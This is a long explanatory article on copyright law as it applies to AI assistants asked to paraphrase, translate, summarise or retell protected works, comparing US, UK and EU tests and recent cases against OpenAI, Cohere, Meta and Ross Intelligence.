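# How AI assistants should handle requests to rework copyrighted material into near-equivalents

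## What copyright protects when the words are changed

Copyright lets an author, or whoever bought the right from the author, decide who may copy a work and who may make new versions of it. It covers novels, articles, lyrics, pictures and computer code, and in most countries it lasts for decades after the author's death. With AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, a user can paste in a chapter and get a paraphrase, translation or summary within seconds. Most of these requests are harmless and come from people who are revising for an exam, read the original language badly, or find the original dull. A few users want a near-equivalent, meaning a text that differs from the source work in wording or form but can serve in its place. How an assistant should treat such requests depends first on what copyright still covers once the wording has changed.

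A short invented story will do as a test case. Suppose that a living author published it, complete, in a magazine:

> Each evening Hanne set the harbour clock eleven minutes fast, so that the ferry sailed before her brother could board it. On the last night of October he came early. He stood under the dial with two tickets and her coat. "You owe me nine years of eleven minutes," he said. "I thought we might spend them on the mainland."

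Here are five requests about it, each with the start of a plausible output:

1. Swap the synonyms. "Every night Hanne put the port clock eleven minutes ahead, so that the boat left before her brother could get on it ..."
2. Translate it into French. "Chaque soir, Hanne avançait de onze minutes l'horloge du port ..."
3. Summarise it in one line. "A woman who has kept her brother from leaving home discovers that he wants her to come with him."
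4. Retell it beat by beat, at full length. "Hanne had charge of the clock on the quay, and at dusk she pushed its hands on by eleven minutes. Her brother missed the boat every time. Then, as October ended, he turned up ahead of the hour, carrying her coat and a ticket for each of them ..."
5. Write a new scene in the same voice. "Every Friday the baker's widow sold Anders a loaf one slice short, so that he would have to come back on Saturday ..."

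A user might paste a story into the conversation (a supplied source) or give only its title and rely on the model to reproduce it from training (a recalled source). *Generating Derivatives* (Bracha, 2024), a law review article on copyright and generative AI, has an example of each. One user pastes in a copyrighted poem and gets back a translation, and another asks for the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" in French. Bracha considers both outputs adaptations. The poem need not have been in the training data. The practical difference is that the first user already has the poem, while the second may be getting the lyrics for the first time.

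What the user does with the output also matters, though less than many people suppose. US law has no general exemption for private use. The rights to distribute, perform and display a work cover only public acts, but the rights to copy it and to prepare new versions cover private acts too, so a paraphrase that never leaves the user's laptop can in principle infringe. In practice, private users rely on fair use and on nobody suing them. EU law lets member states permit private copying by individuals if rightholders receive fair compensation. The United Kingdom introduced a private copying exception in 2014, but the High Court struck it down the following year, leaving private readers chiefly with an exception for non-commercial research and private study. Most of these protections no longer apply once the user publishes the output, and an assistant usually cannot tell whether the user will.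 Whether the user or the company is liable for the output is a separate question, which courts have had to address in cases over song lyrics.

### Reproduction and adaptation

Section 106 of the US copyright statute gives the owner several exclusive rights, including the rights to reproduce the work and to prepare derivative works based on it. In the official text, GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, section 101 defines derivative works to include translations, dramatizations, film versions, abridgments, condensations and "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted." The definition also covers editorial revisions and annotations if the result, taken as a whole, is an original work of authorship, so polishing someone else's essay can raise the same issue as translating it.

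Copyright once gave owners less control over reworked versions. Bracha recounts that in the mid-nineteenth century American judges took a "copy" to mean a close replica, and often let people translate or dramatize a work without the owner's permission. In 1853 a federal court in Pennsylvania held that an unauthorized German translation of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* did not infringe Harriet Beecher Stowe's copyright. Congress widened the law in stages and added the current right over derivative works to the statute in 1976.

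Most other countries have similar rules under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Article 8 gives authors the right of translation, and Article 12 gives them the right to authorise adaptations, arrangements and other alterations. Article 2(3) protects a translation as an original work "without prejudice to the copyright in the original work". A human translator of the story about Hanne could therefore own a copyright in the French sentences and still need the author's permission to publish them.

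The line between reproducing a work and making a derivative of it is blurry, and a paraphrase could fall on either side. American courts rarely draw the line, because infringing either right has much the same consequences.

### Ideas, access and coincidence

Copyright in the story protects the author's expression, meaning the sentences, the particular sequence of incidents, and any characters the author has made specific enough. Section 102(b) of the US statute excludes ideas, methods, concepts, principles and discoveries, and the Berne Convention excludes news of the day and facts that are mere items of press information. Style in the broad sense counts as an idea. In a 1972 decision that Bracha quotes, a federal court in Illinois gave the example of Picasso, who might hold copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women, but could not stop another artist from painting three women in the Cubist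 manner unless that artist substantially copied his own treatment.

Infringement also requires copying. Learned Hand, a New York appeals judge whose opinions still dominate this area, wrote in 1936 that even someone who by magic composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" without having known it would be its author. Copiers seldom admit it, so claimants prove copying indirectly, by pointing to similarities and showing that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a reasonable possibility of having seen it. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes access as the gateway to a claim. Without it, courts attribute even very close similarity to coincidence, unless the similarity is so striking that it proves access by itself.

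When a user supplies the source, similarity in the assistant's output can't be dismissed as coincidence, because the conversation itself proves access. Access is harder to prove when the model recalls the source from training. The law still requires only a reasonable possibility of access, but Mukherjee and Chang observe that a developer that has scraped text on a huge scale can attribute any overlap to chance and demand proof that the model was trained on the particular book. Claimants seldom have the training records to show this.

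### How courts compare the two texts

A claimant who has shown copying must still show that the defendant took enough protected expression. US courts call this substantial similarity and have never settled on one way to measure it.

The basic idea comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). Anne Nichols had written *Abie's Irish Rose*, a play in which the son of a Jewish family marries the daughter of an Irish one, to the fury of both fathers. Universal then made a film about a Jewish family, an Irish family and a secret marriage. Hand reasoned that copyright must cover more than the literal text, or a plagiarist could escape by making trivial changes. But a play can also be described in increasingly general terms, by leaving out more and more of what happens, until only its subject remains. At some level of generality, copyright no longer applies, though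 Hand doubted that anyone could ever fix the point. Universal won because what the film shared with the play was too general to be protected.

The same ladder applies to the story about Hanne. Its sixty words are at the bottom. Its details, in their order, come next: the clock eleven minutes fast, the ferry, the last night of October, the two tickets, the coat, the debt of time. The bare plot is higher up, in which a sister tampers with a public clock to keep her brother at home and he answers by inviting her along. The premise is above that (someone sabotages a departure, and the person held back forgives them), and the theme, that love can be possessive, is at the top. The words and the ordered details are expression, which copyright protects, but anyone can use the premise and the theme. A court could rule either way on the bare plot.

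Under the ordinary observer test, an ordinary reader's response determines whether one work takes too much from another. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a songwriter's suit against Cole Porter, the federal appeals court in New York split the inquiry in two. Experts could dissect the tunes to help establish whether Porter had copied at all, but the jury had to decide whether he had taken "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners" that the taking was wrongful. Later courts considered the "total concept and feel" of two works. The test is attractive because it tracks the audience the author is trying to sell to, but its weakness is that this audience responds to the whole work, including elements anyone is free to use.

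Courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, use two tests to decide whether works are similar enough to infringe, and the claimant must pass both. Under the extrinsic test, the court separates protected from unprotected material and compares the protected part on objective criteria, with expert help if needed. For fiction, these criteria are plot, themes, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and sequence of events. Under the intrinsic test, the jury judges similarity as an ordinary reasonable observer would, without expert help. A judge can dismiss a case at the extrinsic stage, and many authors' claims against film studios end there.

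For software, the appeals court in New York went further in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A programmer who moved to Altai had brought Computer Associates' source code, and about 30 per cent of Altai's new program came from it. Altai then had other programmers rewrite those parts without seeing the old code, an early method similar to what engineers call a clean room. The court judged the rewritten version in three steps. In the first, abstraction, it divided the original program into layers, from its overall purpose down through its modules to single instructions. In the second, filtration, it removed from every layer the ideas, anything dictated by efficiency or by outside circumstances such as hardware or compatibility, and anything already in the public domain. In the third, comparison, it checked how much of the remaining material the defendant had taken and how important that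 part was. It found that the rewritten version did not infringe. Applied to the story, filtration would remove the harbour, the ferry and the quarrelling siblings as stock material, but would leave the doctored clock and the debt repaid as an invitation, at least as the author worked them out.

British courts start instead from the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which forbids copying the whole of a work or "any substantial part" of it. Judges decide whether a part is substantial by its quality rather than its length. In *Designers Guild v Russell Williams* (2000), a dispute over a fabric design of stripes and flowers, the House of Lords explained that once a court has found copying, it should ask whether the copied features form a substantial part of the claimant's work, not whether the two designs look alike overall. But in *Baigent v Random House* (2007), the Court of Appeal held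 that the themes Dan Brown had drawn from an earlier book of speculative history for *The Da Vinci Code* were too general to protect. British law also has a separate adaptation right, but for prose it covers only a short list of acts that includes translation and not paraphrase, so a claim over a paraphrase has to rest on the right of reproduction.

The European Union's current test for copyright infringement comes from a case about furniture. A Swedish maker of dining tables and the Swiss maker of the USM Haller shelving system had sued two retailers, Mio and konektra, over lookalikes, and the national courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to test for infringement. *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment of 4 December, states that a court must determine whether the second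 object recognisably reproduces creative elements of the protected work. Neither a shared overall impression nor the work's degree of originality is relevant. Independently creating a similar design is not infringement, but the mere possibility that someone could have done so is no ground for refusing protection.

Copying even a small part of a work can infringe copyright. Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art*, a commentary on the case, traces this part of the judgment back to *Infopaq* (2009), a ruling about eleven-word extracts from newspapers. The commentary objects that the meaning of "recognisable" is unclear because the Court did not say who must recognise the copied material. It also objects that the Court took the word from a case about sound recordings, which the law protects because of the investment in them, whether or not they are original.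 The complaint seems fair. A later judgment, from April 2026, may help settle whose recognition counts. According to *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche*, a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, that judgment's reference to a "person who is familiar with that existing work" might also help explain recognisability. This standard would make a difference because someone who knows the original will recognise far more of it than someone who doesn't.

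### The five outputs under the tests

The likely answers to the question "did this output take protected expression?", before any defence, are these:

| Output | US lay observer | US dissection (extrinsic test, *Altai*) | UK substantial part | EU recognisable elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | Yes, if the observer reads French | Yes | Yes, as an adaptation | Yes |
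| One-line summary | No | No | No | No |
| Beat-by-beat retelling | Uncertain | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| New scene, same voice | Probably not | No | No | No, unless a telling detail carries over |

Tests of likeness don't suit the translation well, because it shares little with the original beyond a proper name, and a reader who doesn't know French would see no resemblance. Legislation and treaties resolve this by covering translation explicitly. The synonym swap is the easy case because the changes are the trivial kind that Hand had in mind.

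A one-line summary keeps only the premise and none of the author's expression, so being short does not make it an abridgment or condensation in the statutory sense. A longer, more detailed summary can infringe. In 1993 the federal appeals court in New York held that a guidebook to the television series *Twin Peaks* infringed, in part because it retold the episodes in such detail. Judges have begun to make a similar distinction for summaries written by AI.

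The tests diverge on the retelling. Every sentence is new, and a lay reader might find that it feels different, flatter and more explanatory. Dissection points toward infringement, because the sequence of events, the characters and the substance of the dialogue all survive filtration. The closest decided case is *Penguin Random House v. Colting* (2017), about illustrated children's guides that retold novels such as *Breakfast at Tiffany's* in simple language. The court found infringement and rejected fair use. Bracha quotes the line that the guides "basically retell the story of plaintiffs' works in another medium." A prose retelling for adults stays in the same medium and is a closer substitute for the original, so a court would probably find that it infringes. That is somewhat less certain for this story because its sixty words contain few incidents, and a judge might treat several of them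 as unprotected ideas.

The tests split differently on the new scene. It has its own people and events, so dissecting it would leave nothing protected from the original, but a lay observer asked about total concept and feel could be less sure. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a court held that a film poster infringed a *New Yorker* cover showing a New Yorker's view of the world, relying in part on the striking stylistic relationship between the two. Under EU law, overall impression does not count, but small borrowed details matter more. If the assistant gave the baker's widow a clock that ran eleven minutes fast, an American juror might disregard one borrowed detail in a different story, while a European court would have to consider whether the detail was a creative element and whether a reader could recognise it. An assistant that checked only for general resemblance, or only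 for borrowed details, would miss one of these risks.

### Fair use after *Campbell* and *Warhol*

An output that takes protected expression can still be lawful in the United States as fair use. Under Section 107 of the Copyright Act, courts must weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the source work; the amount and importance of what the user took; and the effect on the source work's potential market or value.

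Two Supreme Court decisions govern the first fair use factor. *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) concerned 2 Live Crew's rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Court held that a commercial parody can be fair use, and that judges should ask whether the new work merely replaces the original or is "transformative", meaning that it adds something with a further purpose or different character. Some lower courts then came close to treating any new meaning or look as transformative enough.

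*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) narrowed this. Warhol had made silkscreens from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, and in 2016 the foundation licensed one of them for a magazine cover. Goldsmith licensed photographs for the same sort of use, and the Court held that the first factor favoured her. It reasoned that the definition of a derivative work includes the word "transformed", so if any new expression made a use "transformative", the owner's right over derivatives would be worth little. The degree of transformation must therefore "go beyond that required to qualify as a derivative". Flynn and Tagavi quote this crucial passage at length in *Missed Anthropic Perspectives & Mixed AI Meta-Phors Cloud Copyright Law*. Where two works share the same or a highly similar purpose and the second use is commercial, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use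 unless the user has some other justification. The decision covered only the first factor and that one licence.

Changing the words or the language of a story does not make the output transformative. The synonym swap, the translation and the retelling all serve the same purpose as the original, which is to let someone read the story. The second fair use factor also weighs against them, because the source work is fiction and courts give more room to uses of factual writing. So does the third, because they take the whole story or its core. If the user publishes any of the three, the fourth factor weighs against them too, because the retelling competes for the same readers and translation is a market that authors ordinarily license.

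Suppose instead that a student pastes in the story and asks for a French version to practise reading. The text is the same, but the purpose is now private, noncommercial study and no sales are lost, so the case for fair use is good. The case would be stronger still if the student asked for notes on how the ending works, because criticism has a purpose the story does not serve. *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) rests on a similar distinction. Google had scanned millions of books without permission, but searchers saw only snippets of about an eighth of a page. The appeals court held that these snippets gave information about the books without providing a competing substitute for them.

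Europe has no open-ended equivalent of fair use. Its legislation lists particular exceptions, including quotation, parody and pastiche, the last of which appears to permit the fifth request. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies scope of exception for 'pastiche'* reports that the CJEU set out the scope of that exception on 14 April 2026, in a dispute over a musical sample. In The IPKat's reading, the Court refused to let pastiche cover every form of creative reuse and looked for an objective justification for the borrowing. A user who takes only a voice does not need the exception, because that does not infringe copyright.

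### How far the derivative right reaches

Under all these tests, infringement depends on what the output contains. Some copyright owners have tried to avoid this requirement by relying on their right to control derivative works. They argue that a model is based on the works in its training data and its outputs are based on the model, so every output is a derivative work, whether or not it resembles any particular work.

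*Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* (2025), by Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the US Copyright Office, laid much of the groundwork for this view but did not go quite so far. Training splits each text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns them into strings of numbers that record how the tokens relate to one another. Charlesworth argues that the works therefore remain in the model in encoded form, and that the model can properly be regarded as a derivative or a compilation of them. The evidence includes court complaints that show GPT-4 reproducing *New York Times* articles almost word for word and Claude reproducing song lyrics. On outputs, Charlesworth accepts that copyright does not protect style as a general concept, but argues that an imitation that picks up the distinctive elements of an artist's body of work may be similar enough to infringe, as in *Steinberg*.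 Even when it is not, Charlesworth takes a recognisable imitation as a sign that the developer copied the artist's work in training.

Bracha rejects the broad theory on two grounds. A derivative work must incorporate expression traceable to a particular work, and that expression must meet the ordinary standard of substantial similarity. Otherwise, anyone could avoid the limits on the reproduction right, including the rule against owning ideas, by calling the claim a derivative-work claim. Several judges have agreed. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2023), the court called the claim that a language model is itself a derivative work "nonsensical" and required the plaintiffs to allege some similarity between the outputs and their books. In *Tremblay* (2024), a court dismissed a similar claim against OpenAI because the plaintiffs had not alleged such similarity.

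Bracha would then go further than the courts have and confine the derivative right to adaptation, which means recasting a whole work, or a primary part of it, in a new medium. A new language counts as a new medium, so the translation of the Hanne story is the clearest example. The synonym swap and the retelling would fall under the reproduction right, and the summary and the new scene would be permitted. The statute does not quite fit this scheme, because Congress listed abridgment and condensation as derivative works, and a shortened novel is still a novel in the same language. Bracha maintains that the listed examples easily fit the definition, but that is hard to accept for these two. The disagreement matters little for the five outputs, because an abridgment that keeps enough expression infringes the reproduction right anyway.

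Bracha is more persuasive about outputs. When the user supplies the source, comparing the two texts is enough to tell whether the result copies it, and the model's training is irrelevant. Charlesworth's evidence carries more weight when the model recalls the source, because it shows that someone who never had a text can get most of it by giving only the title. Charlesworth also doubts that developers can filter such outputs reliably, since software has trouble identifying close but inexact copies and even more trouble identifying infringing derivatives that match nothing exactly, which are the kind of output a request for a near-equivalent produces.

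### Two uses of the word "laundering"

Writers on AI and copyright use "laundering" for two practices that have little in common. In everyday use, it means asking an assistant to rework a protected text or program into a version different enough to pass as new. Mukherjee and Chang use it for a practice within the AI industry, in which a developer trains a first model on copyrighted books, filters its outputs to remove obvious copying, and trains a second model on what is left. The second model may supply training data for a third. After a few generations, any overlap with the books looks accidental, and an author cannot prove access or similarity.

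Mukherjee and Chang borrow their remedy from criminal procedure, where courts exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search. If a court ruled that training the first model infringed copyright, courts would presume that later models derived principally from it are tainted, and the developers would have to prove that their models have an independent and lawful origin or rebuild them. Developers could then be liable even if no output resembled a book. Mukherjee and Chang propose this large departure from the tests above because they think those tests cannot work when there is nothing left to compare.

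Reworking on request has no such problem of proof, at least when the user supplies the source, because the original and the new version are in the same conversation. The difficulty is deciding when the word applies. A user who asks for the premise of the Hanne story and writes a different story from it has taken only what copyright leaves free, however close the inspiration. But if the user asks for the same text with new synonyms, the result hides its origin and keeps all of the protected expression except the surface wording.

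## Summaries of novels, rewrites of news and reworded case notes

US judges have begun to decide how much an AI system's summary may take from its source. The federal trial court in Manhattan issued three rulings on the question in 2025, one about novels and two about news articles. A separate dispute, over a start-up that trained its search engine on reworded notes from a legal publisher, reached a federal appeals court in 2026.

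All three Manhattan rulings were on motions to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. Denying the motion is therefore not a finding of infringement. The defendant can still win at summary judgment, where a judge decides any issue on which no reasonable jury could disagree, or at trial. Granting the motion is the stronger result, because the claim fails even if the facts the claimant alleges are true.

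### ChatGPT on *A Game of Thrones*

The case about novels is a class action against OpenAI by authors including George R. R. Martin, who wrote *A Game of Thrones*. They object both to OpenAI's copying of their books for training and to what ChatGPT writes about the books. OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to dismiss the claim about ChatGPT's outputs. *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss*, an alert from the law firm Banner Witcoff, reports that OpenAI argued at a hearing on 8 October 2025 that the authors had sued over scraping and had not claimed ChatGPT's summaries as a further infringement. Stein still questioned OpenAI's lawyers about the summaries of Martin's books.

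OpenAI also argued that many summaries don't infringe copyright. Awesome Capital's *OpenAI Must Face Copyright Infringement* (2025), a blog post on the ruling, repeats the company's example that anyone may summarize the last chapter of Mary Roberts Rinehart's mystery *The Door* as "the butler did it". That is clearly right, but the outputs Stein considered were much more detailed.

Stein denied the motion on 27 October 2025, relying on two outputs about Martin's books, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). One summarized the main plot lines of *A Game of Thrones* in a few hundred words. The other outlined an alternative sequel to the second novel, *A Clash of Kings*. Stein applied the "more discerning observer" test, a variant of the ordinary observer test for works that mix protected and unprotected material. The observer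 should set aside the unprotected parts before comparing the works. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes the key finding that the summary conveyed the novel's overall tone and feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original."

Lawyers have sometimes overstated Stein's ruling. He concluded that a reasonable jury could find the summary similar, as quoted in *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?* on the copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY* says he found the outputs substantially similar, which a judge cannot do on a motion to dismiss. It also quotes the passage in which Stein declined to suggest any view on fair use.

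Even for a ruling on the complaint, it is generous to the authors. Copyright doesn't protect themes, so the finding has to rest on the plot and characters. The novel is nearly 300,000 words long, and the summary keeps its main turns but hardly any of its prose. Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, pointed out soon afterwards that the same reasoning would threaten Wikipedia's plot summaries. The 1993 decision on the *Twin Peaks* guidebook does support Stein and binds courts in Manhattan, but that book retold whole episodes in detail. OpenAI may find it easier to defend the summary as fair use than to dispute the similarity, because the summary tells people what happens in the novel but is nothing like reading it.

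The novel was a recalled source here, though ChatGPT could have learned the plot from the many reviews, fan sites and encyclopedias that retell it rather than from the book itself. Indirect copying still counts as copying, so this is of limited use to OpenAI in court. But it means that a model's ability to summarise a book is weak evidence that it could also reproduce the text.

The case has since moved on to the evidence. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial, and on 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside organisations (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The central issue is whether training was fair use. A year earlier, *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?* noted that OpenAI would get another chance at this stage to defeat the claim over outputs.

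### Bullet points and "substitutive summaries"

A summary of a news article is harder to challenge, because so much of the article is fact. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom that publishes *Mother Jones*, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a case that Stein hears alongside the *New York Times*'s. It complained, among other things, that the companies' chatbots answered prompts about its articles with bulleted abridgments. *Judge Stein dismisses some but not all claims v. OpenAI and Microsoft* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) sets out a March 2025 order in which Stein let several of the news organisations' other claims go ahead, including direct infringement claims over conduct more than three years old. The abridgment claim failed because, as Stein found in his April opinion, the bulleted lists differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure,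 and the facts they shared were free for anyone to use.

The same judge stopped a claim over a list of news facts and, about half a year later, allowed one over a plot summary. The two results are compatible because reporters don't own the real events they cover, while a novelist invents the events in a novel. A sufficiently detailed account of those invented events therefore repeats something the novelist created.

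The third ruling concerns Cohere, a Canadian company whose Command models answer questions for business customers. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic*, Forbes and *The Guardian*, sued it in February 2025, according to Tobitt (2025), in *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*. They objected to what they called "substitutive summaries" of their journalism. According to a note by the law firm Stracher Law, the publishers alleged that Command's summaries mirrored the structure, narrative flow and expressive choices of the original reporting, sometimes repeated it almost word for word, and in some cases appeared to get around paywalls.

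Cohere answered, as nearly every defendant in this area does, that Command "incorporates the abstracted facts into new and original sentences" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss*, 2025). It added that where a summary did copy some expression, it copied very little. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected both arguments on 13 November 2025 and held that the publishers had adequately alleged outputs "quantitatively and qualitatively similar" to their articles, though they still have to prove it. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) records that McMahon also let trademark claims proceed over invented articles that Command had displayed under the publishers' names, so an inaccurate summary can lead to a different kind of liability from a close one.

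Command did not have to rely on memorized articles. News/Media Alliance's *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss*, a statement by the publishers' trade group, mentions a further claim, which Cohere had not challenged, that the company crawls news sites to generate answers in real time. A system that works this way fetches a page when the user asks a question and uses its text to write the answer. The user has not supplied the article and may never see it, so the summary may be the only version they read, as when a system recalls a source from training. But the system also has the full text and can follow it closely, as when the user supplies the source. Paywalls make this worse, since the user may be getting something the publisher charges for.

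### Headnotes turned into questions

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* has gone further than the other cases, and the court has found infringement. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of American judicial opinions. Anyone is free to copy the opinions. Westlaw's editors introduce each opinion with headnotes, short statements of the points of law it decides. Ross was a start-up that wanted to build a rival search engine that would take a legal question in plain English and return relevant passages from opinions.

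The appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross made its training data. Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant as answers. The drafters turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into these questions. The passage they labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross then trained its system on the memos until the system could recognise which passages answered which questions.

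An invented example shows how little rewording this takes:

- *The judge's opinion:* "Having pocketed the rent on the ninth without a word, the plaintiff cannot now be heard to say that it was due on the first."
- *The headnote:* "A landlord who accepts late rent without objection waives the right to evict the tenant for that late payment."
- *The memo question:* "Does a landlord who accepts late rent without objection waive the right to evict the tenant for that late payment?"

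The example also shows how the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, identified copying. A question may resemble a headnote only because both repeat the opinion, which anyone may do. Bibas therefore compared all three texts. An expert for Ross had stated that the questions matching 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes but differed significantly from the opinions. In February 2025, Bibas held that for 2,243 of those headnotes, about four in five, no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Thomson Reuters had claimed infringement of 21,787 headnotes, and Bibas left the rest for trial, as the ABA Journal reported.

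Before that, Bibas had to decide whether a headnote is original enough to protect. In 2023 Bibas thought this depended on how far its wording overlapped with the opinion's. By 2025 the judge had come to think that distilling or explaining part of an opinion could itself be creative, and compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes something new by choosing which marble to cut away. A summary can therefore be a protected source work even when anyone is free to use the text it summarises. For example, if a user pastes in a commercial study guide to *Hamlet* and asks for it in other words, the guide can be protected although the play is not.

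On 29 September 2026, three appeals judges upheld the ruling for Thomson Reuters, rejecting Ross's claim of fair use. Ross's argument was respectable, since its users never saw a headnote, reworded or otherwise, and its search engine returned only passages from public court opinions. But the judges reasoned that Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose while setting out to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms did switch.

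Critics focus on the headnotes themselves. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got merger wrong. Under that doctrine, if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright does not protect the wording, because that would in effect protect the idea. The criticism has some merit, since Westlaw tells its editors to be brief and accurate and generally to follow the court's language, which leaves them little room. But Bibas had limited the ruling to headnotes whose wording was far from the opinion's, and for those the opinion itself shows at least one other way to put the point.

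Ross asked the full appeals court to rehear the appeal, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question," as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused on 2 December 2026 and that Ross's lawyers plan to petition the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court hears only a small fraction of the cases brought to it.

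It is unclear how far the decision reaches. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists three differences from the suits against OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic: Ross's system generated no text, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner. The appeals court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in those suits almost immediately. The finding of copying is the more useful part for requests to reword text, because it does not depend on the technology and shows that changing a statement into a question leaves most of the expression unchanged.

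### Market dilution

Ross harmed Thomson Reuters by competing with a particular product. Some authors argue for a much broader kind of market harm, which came up in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the suit by novelists and other writers over Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use in June 2025 because the writers had produced no real evidence that training on their books had damaged their sales. But he described at length an argument that might have won them the case. A model trained on books can produce huge numbers of competing books very cheaply. Even if nothing in them is copied, they may crowd out human work, so that the typical romance or spy novel sells fewer copies. Chhabria called this market dilution and thought it would often defeat a fair use defence.

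Another San Francisco judge, William Alsup, had rejected a similar argument two days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, likening it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce more competing writers. The question is now before Stein in the OpenAI litigation. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works are waiting for a ruling and several outside briefs attack the dilution theory.

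If courts accept the dilution theory, it will matter a great deal to developers but have very little effect on how an assistant should handle any one request. The theory concerns harm from books that resemble no particular original, so an assistant would not reduce that harm by declining to write a close retelling, and would add to it by writing a wholly original spy novel.

### What makes a summary a substitute

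The rulings look at several features of a summary, and a second invented example helps to keep them apart. Suppose that a local newspaper publishes an investigation, about 1,200 words long, which begins:

> Paul Reiner photographed the Millbrook footbridge once, in the spring of 2017, and filed the same picture every year until the bridge fell. Each year it showed the same patch of rust in the corner and the same child, at the same age, on a tricycle.

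Suppose a user asks an assistant what is in the article. The assistant could list the facts: the Millbrook footbridge has collapsed, its yearly inspection reports had reused a single photograph since 2017, and the inspector was Paul Reiner. Or it could paraphrase the article: "Reiner took one photo of the footbridge in spring 2017 and submitted it annually until the collapse. In the picture the rust never got worse, and the child on the tricycle never got any older."

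Both answers report the same facts. The paraphrase also copies the reporter's idea of showing the fraud through the rust and the child, in the same order and for the same effect. Cohere could correctly say that the sentences in either answer are new, but that does little to settle whether the answer is a near-equivalent of the article. If Command wrote the way the publishers allege, its summaries were like the paraphrase. The lists in the Center for Investigative Reporting's case were closer to the first answer.

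**Length** is the easiest feature to measure but a poor guide on its own. A copyright claim over a summary of a few hundred words survived a motion to dismiss, even though the summary was a tiny fraction of the novel's length. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had quoted some 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, because those words were the heart of the book. Length does limit how much else a summary can convey, so one of three lines has no room for the rust and the child.

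Copying the order of an article can contribute to infringement, even though the facts in it are free to use. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), a company sold English abstracts of Japanese business news, and the appeals court in New York held that most of the abstracts at issue infringed. They had followed the articles almost sentence by sentence, giving the facts in the sequence and groupings the journalists had chosen. A summary that starts with the most important fact and arranges the rest by topic avoids copying that structure, and is usually easier to read. This is harder with a novel, because a plot summary that scrambles the events is useless.

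Bibas protected the **selection of detail** in the headnotes. A summariser who picks out the three facts a reader needs is using their own judgment, but one who keeps the author's chosen details where the author used them copies the author's judgment along with the facts.

Stein relied on tone in both rulings, though it is the feature judges handle least convincingly. The bulleted lists did not sound like journalism, which counted in the defendants' favour. It is hard to see how a few hundred words of flat synopsis convey the feel of *A Game of Thrones*, unless "feel" here mostly means plot. Tone is better evidence when a user has asked for it, for example by asking an assistant to shorten an article but keep the writer's voice.

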